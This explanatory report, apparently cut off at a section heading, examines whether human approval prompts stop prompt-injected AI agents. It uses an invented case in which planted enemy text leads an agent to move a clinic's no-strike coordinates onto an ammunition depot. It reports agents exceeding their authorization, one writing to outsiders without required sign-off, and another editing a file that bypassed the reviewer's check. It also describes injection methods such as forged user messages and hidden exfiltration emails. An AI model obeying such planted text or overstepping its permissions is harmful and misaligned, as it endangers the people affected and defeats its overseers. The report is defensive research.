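# Operator Approval as a Defense Against Hijacked Military AI Agents

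## How an approval prompt is supposed to stop a hijacked agent

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as searching a database, sending a message, editing a record or running a command. It chooses each step based on the text it has read so far, some of which comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Any action the agent proposes or takes as a result is a hijacked action. Military agents are exposed to this attack when they sort captured documents, intercepted messages or enemy websites, because an adversary may have written that text to target them.

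The usual safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent takes a consequential action, meaning one that is hard or impossible to undo, such as firing a weapon, deleting or disclosing data, or cutting off a system. Developers identify these actions and place an approval gate before each one, which blocks the agent until a human approves. The human decides using an approval prompt, a screen or message that describes the proposed action and lets them approve or reject it.

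An approval prompt is a strong defense in theory, because a hijacked agent can propose whatever the attacker likes but can't carry it out unless the operator approves. That operator, however, may have hundreds of prompts to answer in a shift, little time for each, and long experience of a machine that is nearly always right. Nobody has published a field measurement of how often military operators refuse hijacked actions, so the evidence comes from software developers using coding agents, a cryptocurrency theft, nurses who double-check drug doses, missile crews, and officers who approve targets.

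### A clinic, a depot and a captured ledger

Suppose a brigade headquarters uses a staff agent to keep its records current. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The records include a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, shrines and other places that the brigade may not attack. Soldiers bring in a supply ledger from an abandoned enemy post, and the agent translates it and compares it with the brigade's records.

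The enemy has added a few lines to one page, falsely claiming that the district clinic moved in the spring and that the civil affairs office has confirmed the move. The lines include a new grid reference and a request that records assistants correct the entry. The clinic has not moved, and the new grid reference is that of an ammunition depot two kilometres away. The agent accepts the report as true and the request as reasonable, and proposes to change the clinic's coordinates on the no-strike list. If the change goes through, the list will protect the depot instead of the clinic.

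The change is consequential, so an approval gate holds it. An operator sees a prompt that reads "Correct clinic grid reference, confirmed by civil affairs" and has two buttons.

### Why developers ask a person at all

Developers have been trying to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in ledgers and other data since 2022, when the term prompt injection appeared, but the weakness comes from how language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases with queries that keep commands separate from data, but a language model has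 no such separation. It predicts the next token, roughly the next piece of a word, from all the text in front of it, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit what a hijacked model can do.

The post also relays a simple rule: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the brigade's agent could not change the no-strike list while it had the ledger open. That would work, but it would also remove much of the reason for having the agent, since the headquarters wants captured papers to change its records when the papers are right. An approval gate is a compromise in which the agent may propose the change and a person decides whether to make it.

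OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar design, based on experience with ChatGPT. The most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists play on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack disguised as a routine email about a company restructuring, which stated that the reader's assistant had full authorization to fetch and submit employee details. It worked 50% of the time in testing. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI relies first on training, which it says makes the agent refuse in most of the attacks known to the company. As a backup, a mechanism called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information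 and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI doesn't report how often users decline.

There is also an argument that some such second line of defense will always be necessary. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) considers two states of the world that an agent cannot tell apart. In the brigade's case, the clinic has really moved in one state, and an enemy wrote the lines in the other. If the agent has no means of checking, it sees the same text in both, so any policy it follows must make the change with the same probability *p*. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks a proper correction with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to one, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

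The same researchers also ran the attack, using an automated attacker that rewrote emails to an AI assistant until the assistant sent a message its user had not authorized. The attacker had up to three runs of 15 tries per scenario and succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the proof does not establish that an indistinguishable pair of situations will always exist. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. The agent could settle some claims by checking cryptographic signatures and others by consulting outside records. They also list asking the user as an option, but this helps the agent tell the two situations apart only if the user knows, or can find out, something that the agent cannot.

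Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for human approval at the moment of action. None had adopted the alternative that many researchers favour, in which a second model judges whether each action fits the user's intent. Wang and colleagues interpret this convergence as large-scale validation of human participation, but it seems weaker evidence than that. It shows that companies can build approval gates and that customers will put up with them, but not whether customers refuse the right requests. Wang and colleagues themselves call current practice broken, with a single coding task setting off dozens of prompts.

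### The five conditions

For the gate to save the clinic, five things must all hold.

An approval prompt appears only for actions that someone decided in advance need approval, and the list may cover deleting a no-strike entry but not editing one. An operator tired of approving spelling corrections may also have ticked a box that lets all edits through. Wang and colleagues warn that these "always allow" choices accumulate, with each one widening what the agent may do unwatched and nothing narrowing it again. A gate that consists only of an instruction to the model is weaker still. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the user told an assistant that outside communication needed sign-off. Two of the three models always followed the rule, but GPT-5.2 wrote to outsiders without sign-off in 12% of scenarios, even though no attacker was involved.

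The prompt has to be true, and in the example it is not. The agent wrote the description and took the words "confirmed by civil affairs" from the ledger. This is an adversary-shaped summary, a description on an approval prompt that an attacker has influenced so that it misstates the action. Here the screen shows the new coordinates correctly but gives a false reason for them. An attacker who controls the display can misstate the action outright, as happened in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

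An approval prompt can stop a hijacked agent only if the operator reads it. By mid-afternoon, an operator who has already seen 279 prompts that day, all of them fine, may approve the 280th before reading as far as the grid reference.

Reading the prompt carefully helps only if the operator can tell that the action is wrong. In the clinic example, the two grid references differ by a few digits, and nothing on the screen connects the new one with a depot. The operator would need a map, recent imagery or a telephone call to civil affairs to find that out. OpenAI describes a confirmation step that is easier on the user because it displays the data about to be sent. A user who sees a colleague's home address there can spot the problem without further research.

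Last, the operator's refusal has to stop the agent from pursuing the same action by another route. After a refusal, the agent still has the ledger's lines in its working text. It can add a new entry at the depot and flag the old one as a duplicate, or submit the same request to the next shift. When OpenAI's mechanism blocks a transmission, it tells the agent to try another way of completing the task. That is sensible after an innocent mistake, but it encourages an agent that is still following planted text to try again.

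Small weaknesses compound along this chain. If each of the five conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the gate would stop about 77% of hijacked actions (0.95⁵).

### Not looking, and looking at a false description

Two of these failures look the same in a log, which records only an approval for each, but they need different fixes. More time, fewer prompts or a shorter shift may help an operator who approves without looking. Closer attention doesn't help an operator who has carefully read a false description, because the action it describes is a proper one to approve. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument also applies to the human operator. If the prompts for a forged correction and a real one are identical, an operator with nothing else to go on will refuse both equally often.

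An operator's catch rate is the share of hijacked or dangerous actions they refuse, and their false refusal rate is the share of legitimate actions they refuse. These correspond to the hit rate and false alarm rate in psychology. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* uses those terms to describe the work of airport baggage screeners. Neither rate means much alone, since an operator who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. With the identical prompts just described, the two rates must be equal, so an operator who refuses 3% of legitimate requests would also stop 3% of attacks.

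One reason operators might fail to look is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the idea in aviation research in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on AI advice in hiring, quotes in full Mosier's formal definition, which treats automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine when it is wrong, as when an operator approves a hijacked action.

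In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students worked through a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also made six recommendations that were contradicted by instruments on the same screen. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, so they caught about 35%.

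A follow-up study with 144 students tested some remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member, although how much a second person helps may depend on whether that person checks independently or merely confirms. Teaching people about the two kinds of error did help, reducing commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Skitka mentions a companion simulation in which pilots showed the bias too, so it is not limited to students with little at stake in a laboratory. The aid also improved the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. People rely on automation partly because it improves their results. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance on AI erodes the user's ability to control the system in any meaningful way.

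The other cause is habituation, in which an operator pays less attention to a prompt that keeps recurring and is nearly always harmless. This can happen even when the operator doesn't trust the machine. According to *Habituation revisited* (2009), the descriptions that scientists cite most come from two papers, by Thompson and Spencer in 1966 and by Groves and Thompson in 1970. The 2009 definition, which *Habituation to pain* reproduces, is a decline in response caused by repeated stimulation and not by tired senses or muscles.

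In the 2018 study *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell, partly recovered overnight, and fell again. In a three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings on their own phones less and less. The decline was considerably smaller for warnings whose appearance kept changing.

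A 2013 result that Vance and colleagues review may matter more for approval gates. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A hijacked agent's request also appears in the same box as every other request, with different text. Changing the box's colour might regain the operator's attention, but it would not reduce automation bias, because an operator can read a prompt carefully and still trust what the agent says.

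### Rare things are easy to miss

An operator also misses a larger share of bad requests when bad requests are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this effect in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

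Experts show a similar effect in their own workplace. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary caseload of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Evans and colleagues concede that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than rarity. But people would probably try harder with what they take to be real patients, which would lead them to miss fewer cancers in the clinic, not more. Trained airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

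Detection is even worse at the low rates that matter for hijacked agents. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), a study of players looking for illegal items in a baggage-screening game, found that detection fell steeply as an item became less frequent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. One hijacked request in 600 is a rate of 0.17%, just above that lower threshold.

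People miss rare targets partly because they adjust to what they usually see. They become more willing to answer that nothing is there, and they answer sooner, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the effect to straying thoughts. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and interrupted them often to ask whether their minds had wandered. If the result holds outside this one online experiment, shorter periods at the screen would help more than telling operators to be suspicious.

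Most attempts to remove the tendency to miss rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. A headquarters could copy this method by planting harmless fake attacks among the real requests, which would also show how often its operators catch attacks.

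Judging a written request differs from searching an X-ray, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The direction of the effect probably does, because an operator at an approval gate also goes through long stretches with nothing to catch.

### Six hundred requests in eight hours

Suppose the brigade's two operators share 600 requests over an eight-hour shift (these numbers are also invented). Between them they have 16 hours, or 96 seconds per request if neither takes a break. If both had to approve every request, each would have 48 seconds per request. Requests also arrive unevenly. If 200 came in one hour, the two operators working separately would have 36 seconds for each.

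An operator has ample time to read a prompt in 96 seconds, but not to call civil affairs. If a proper check against imagery and outside records takes five minutes, checking all 600 requests would take 50 hours, about three times what the two operators have.

Now let one of the 600 requests be hijacked, and let the operators have a catch rate of 90% and a false refusal rate of 3%. Given the research on rare targets, that is a generous pair of figures. The expected number of true catches is 0.9. The expected number of false refusals is 0.03 × 599, or about 18. So of some 19 refusals in a shift, fewer than one is a true catch:

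0.9 / (0.9 + 18.0) ≈ 0.048, or about 1 in 20.

Whoever investigates the refusals will find many honest requests for every attack, and may reasonably lose interest. The refusals that do stop an attack then lose much of their value as a warning.

Attackers can also try more than once. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in five documents, which lead to five hijacked requests. If operators have a 90% chance of catching each request, the chance that they catch all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one passes. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the same wording always fools the same operator, the attempts pass or fail together. The chance that at least one passes then drops towards 10%, but all five requests get through when the operator is fooled.

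The 41% figure also depends on the brigade carrying on as before after a catch. If the first catch halts the agent and every other agent that has read the planted documents, the enemy gets something through only if the first attempt succeeds, which has a 10% chance. The table repeats the calculation for catch rates borrowed from the studies above. These rates only illustrate scale, since none of the studies measured approval of an agent's actions.

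| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance that at least one of five attempts passes | The same, if the first catch halts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | invented | 41% | 10% |
| 70% | radiologists, cancers in 1% of cases (Evans and colleagues) | 83% | 30% |
| 35% | students with a faulty aid (Skitka) | over 99% | 65% |
| 27% | game players, rarest items (Association for Psychological Science) | over 99% | 73% |

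Nobody knows at the moment of refusal which refusals have caught an attack, so to be sure of halting the agent after a caught attack, the brigade would have to halt it at every refusal, about 19 times in the shift. If an operator needs 20 minutes to clear each stop, the stops use up more than six of the 16 available hours, and the time for each request falls from 96 seconds to about 58. The brigade could instead halt the agent only when an operator suspects an attack, but the operator would then have to recognise that the request is hostile as well as wrong. An operator who refuses the clinic's new coordinates as a clerical error leaves the agent running, with the enemy's lines still in its working text.

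## Coding agents: 1,053 testers and one planted dangerous command

Developers who use coding agents answer dozens of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by the AI company Anthropic in August 2026, reports how often people answering such prompts catch a dangerous command. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it shows an approval prompt before most of these actions. For the experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, since only the displayed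 text had changed.

The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that can take the human approver's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

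The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the planted command. If the testers who had answered 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than habituation.

The experiment mainly tested one of the five conditions for stopping a hijacked action, which is that people read the prompt. A prompt always appeared, it showed the dangerous command openly, and the danger was meant to be obvious. A hijacked agent's request may be much harder to recognise, as the change to the clinic's coordinates would be. Suppose the brigade's operators did exactly as well as these testers. With 300 requests each, at 96 seconds per request, they would reach their fiftieth after 80 minutes. If their catch rate then dropped to 5%, an attacker's first attempt would have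 a 95% chance of succeeding at any point in the rest of the shift.

### What the testers would add to the reviewer

The two checks can be combined so that a command runs only if both the reviewer and the human allow it. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
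|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The human adds about half a percentage point.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or 5%. If the testers and the reviewer made their mistakes independently, the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% would predict about 16. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous, which made the testers less likely to catch the ones the reviewer missed.

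How a designer connects the two checks matters far more than that half point. If the human could overrule the reviewer's blocks, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13%. Claude Code allows this in some cases. The agent may ask the user for permission after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A person would probably look harder at a command that a reviewer had just blocked, but the experiment didn't test that.

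The experiment also did not test people working behind a reviewer. The testers saw an ordinary stream of prompts, and the combined figures come from matching their answers with the reviewer's. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests a day would have more time for each, and a larger share of them would be dangerous. Both should raise the catch rate, though knowing that a machine had already checked the requests could lower it. The half point also reflects only a second look at the same text. An operator who phones civil affairs about the clinic gets evidence that no reviewer of the text has, and the experiment does not show how much that call would help.

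### What developers approve in everyday use

Developers approve nearly everything in ordinary work too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, which could come from better agents or a different mix of users as easily as from less careful review.

Many developers have also turned off some prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These settings do not meet the first of the five conditions.

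Many users may well click by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but careful users could have the same rate. Suppose two developers each see the same 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. One refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless commands they would rather handle differently. The other refuses 30 at random, which would stop an average of 0.3 dangerous commands. Both have approved 97% of the prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI puts its approval rate at around 99%, even though it examines every request and can't get bored. A planted dangerous command is a clearer test of whether users are paying attention, because the experimenters know in advance that it should be refused.

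Some developers who approve without looking may be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same span, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Suspicion of a dangerous action does not appear among the main reasons. Watching and stepping in also works best when people can undo mistakes. In the same research, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface appeared irreversible.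 A headquarters that requires approval only before consequential actions cannot count on being able to undo a mistaken one.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually arrives before the work has started and describes it in ordinary language, on a matter where the developer already has preferences. Rejecting it is also an easy way to get a better result. None of this is true of a technical command that interrupts the work after dozens of earlier requests. Many rejections presumably mean "do it differently", so the 39% doesn't measure how often developers catch dangerous actions. It does suggest that the same people will read a prompt when it gives them something to decide.

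However, an agent often makes its plan before it reads the text that hijacks it. The brigade's operator could approve a sensible plan to translate the ledger and update the records before the agent had read the enemy's instructions. The plan would then help only if a person or program compared each later action with it.

People can also engage closely with an agent's proposals and still take its side. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial in which 50 analysts trained in causal inference studied a dataset with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices,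 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Following the agent was not a mistake, because both options were reasonable, but an attacker who controls the agent's preferences could sway an expert's analysis in the same way.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's reviewer examines only some actions, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing a file inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse such edits later. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reasons through the actions the first one flagged, which reduces wrongful blocks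 to 0.4%. Anthropic measured both rates on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because hostile instructions arrive through them. The reviewer can often judge a command without either. If a planted line tells the agent to send a project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer sees a command the user never requested and can block it without knowing where the instruction came from.

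The brigade's operator, by contrast, sees a description in the agent's words that repeats the enemy's claim of confirmation by civil affairs. A reviewer built to Anthropic's design would not see that claim, so the claim could not persuade it. But it also could not tell whether the new grid reference came from a captured ledger or a genuine report. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. If the user has asked the agent to keep the records current, a change of coordinates may look like part of the task.

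Anthropic's best-known error rate for the reviewer concerns overeager actions, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, perhaps by using a password it happened to find. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases, or about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

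The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid blocking so much legitimate work. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%. None of these rates is comparable to the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample favours actions that people noticed.

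The reviewer does much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as a request to cancel "the stale jobs" on a system where some jobs belonged to colleagues. Claude Code attempted 253 changes, of which 142 exceeded what the user had authorized, and 115 of those went through, a miss rate of 81%. Ji and colleagues stress that they designed the requests to be hard, so the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work.

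More than a third of the 253 changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. It wasn't trying to evade the check. Of the actions it did examine, the reviewer missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. The brigade's no-strike list could have the same weakness. If the list is a file in the agent's working folder, a rule that exempts routine edits would let the clinic's new coordinates through without machine or human review.

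### The July injection tests

Neither the planted command nor the overeager actions involved an attacker. To test attacks, Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with planted instructions meant to cause something irreversible, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automated reviewer running.

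Most of the protection seems to come from the models themselves. Even with permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average across Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. That rate would mean two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to catch. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

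The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario resemble one another, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. More seriously, the designers tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. An attacker who can practise on the actual target may do far better, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did. An enemy intelligence service could do the same if it obtained the brigade's model or a closely related one.

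Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, came closer to testing the reviewer against an opponent. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of all the attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

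No human approver took part in any of these tests, so they don't measure how often a developer would refuse a hijacked action in Claude Code.

### How much the 13.6% can bear

Anthropic published the experiment in the post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default for most subscribers, so a low human score supported its own product decision. It has not released the planted commands or described the testers' experience. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which makes the 13.6% figure hard to interpret. Users in everyday work refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, they could somewhat distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones early in a session, but hardly at all after 50 prompts.

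No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts its main lesson, that people stop paying attention when an agent keeps asking them to click "OK". But he points out that the automated reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of the injection results. Later in August, he relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that harmful code could run under the reviewer, though Willison agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection.

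Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This supports the experiment but is not conclusive, because users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier projects. Also, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

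The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read the command, and so does an officer whose approval could expose a clinic to attack. The testers were also not trained operators with a checklist, a supervisor and a duty to account for each decision. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Real stakes and training might raise the catch rate well above 13.6%, but the size of the increase is unknown, and the radiologists who had both still missed 30% of rare cancers.

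The planted prompt was also truthful, which probably made the testers' task easier than a real operator's. Even when a prompt shows the command accurately, the operator may not be able to tell what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command can be harmless in one folder and destroy the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command called a tool that did hidden damage. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on which of six existing safeguards was used. One of the six was Claude Code's reviewer running on a different model. Their own system, which first runs the command in a sealed workspace and shows an AI approver what it did, reduced the figure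 to 7.8%. A person who sees only the command is missing the same information as the weaker systems, however carefully they read.

By December 2026, the automated reviewer was the default for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The same page still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and the August announcement advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment's results only if people examine a few important changes much more carefully than the testers examined a stream of prompts. The high rejection rate for plans makes that plausible, but Anthropic has not published how often such reviews catch dangerous actions.

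## Hijacked assistants: what 303 users noticed

Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command, but the user of a hijacked assistant more often receives competent work with the attacker's change somewhere inside it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice, using 303 participants recruited online, most of them regular users of AI. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent that an attack had compromised. The attack worked through planted instructions that the agent read in five of the tasks, through what the agent had stored or carried over from earlier work in three, and through the description of a tool it used in one.

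One task was to produce a medical report from a patient's depression questionnaire. Hidden text in the file made the agent miscalculate the score, so the report classified a patient who was not severely depressed as high risk. A participant could have caught this by adding up the answers. In another task, the participant used the agent to manage an inbox. One email contained instructions for the agent to collect personal details from the other messages, send them to the attacker, and delete both the request and the reply, which left very little for the participant to find.

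The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the attacks succeeded in about 99% of trial runs. Newer models resist more attacks, but this matters little here because the experiment is about what people do once an attack has worked.

### Three kinds of warning

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The mildest was a notice shown once at the start. The second was a small icon and message shown beside every answer. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and halted work until the participant acknowledged it. Li and colleagues later asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

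| Warning | Tasks in which the user noticed something | Technical professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Standing reminder | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that halts work | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of people, but they match the data only as shares of tasks. Of the 303 users, 85 (28%) noticed an attack at some point.

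Far fewer users could say what the attack was. Li and colleagues report that 2.7% identified it correctly, but in their breakdown that figure applies only to users who saw the one-time notice. Among those who saw the halting alert, it was 17.2%. The difference between noticing and identifying an attack matters if the brigade halts its agent only when an operator recognises one.

These figures measure how many users reported noticing something odd, not how many would have stopped it. Nobody in the experiment had an approval prompt to refuse, and a person can notice something odd and still approve it, or refuse a request for an unrelated reason. The question itself may also have helped some users remember. The overall rate of 14.1% happens to be close to the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused the planted command, but that figure measures refusal rather than noticing.

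The experiment also had no group working with an agent that had not been hijacked, so it gives no estimate of a false refusal rate. The warnings may have made participants more likely to call any output questionable without making them better at telling good output from bad. The rise in correct identifications suggests at least some real improvement, unless the alert itself told participants what was wrong.

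An alert of this kind also depends on detecting suspicious output. The experimenters knew where the attacks were because they had planted them, but a headquarters would need software to pick out the hijacked request. Software that could do this reliably could block the request instead of alerting the operator.

### Group sizes that don't agree

According to the paper's method description, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the percentages in the results are based on groups of 183, 60 and 60. Weighting the three groups' rates by the unequal sizes gives the reported overall rate of 14.1%, whereas the balanced sizes would give 17.8%.

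Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and how much it matters depends on the reason. If they ran a larger group with the one-time notice and described the assignment wrongly, the comparison is still valid. If they ran that group first and added the other warnings later, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the warnings. In the worst case, they moved 82 people into the one-time group afterwards, for instance because those people had overlooked their reminder or alert. That would put the least attentive participants in the one-time group and make the stronger warnings look more effective than they are.

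Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the one-time notice and the other two warnings, the standing reminder and the alert that halts work, even if each person's three answers count as only one. The reminder and the alert differ by only nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. So the experiment gives fair evidence that a notice at the start does little, which is plausible because only 24% of those who got it remembered seeing it. It gives no good evidence that halting work is better than a standing reminder, and how much either one helps is uncertain.

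### When checking is expensive

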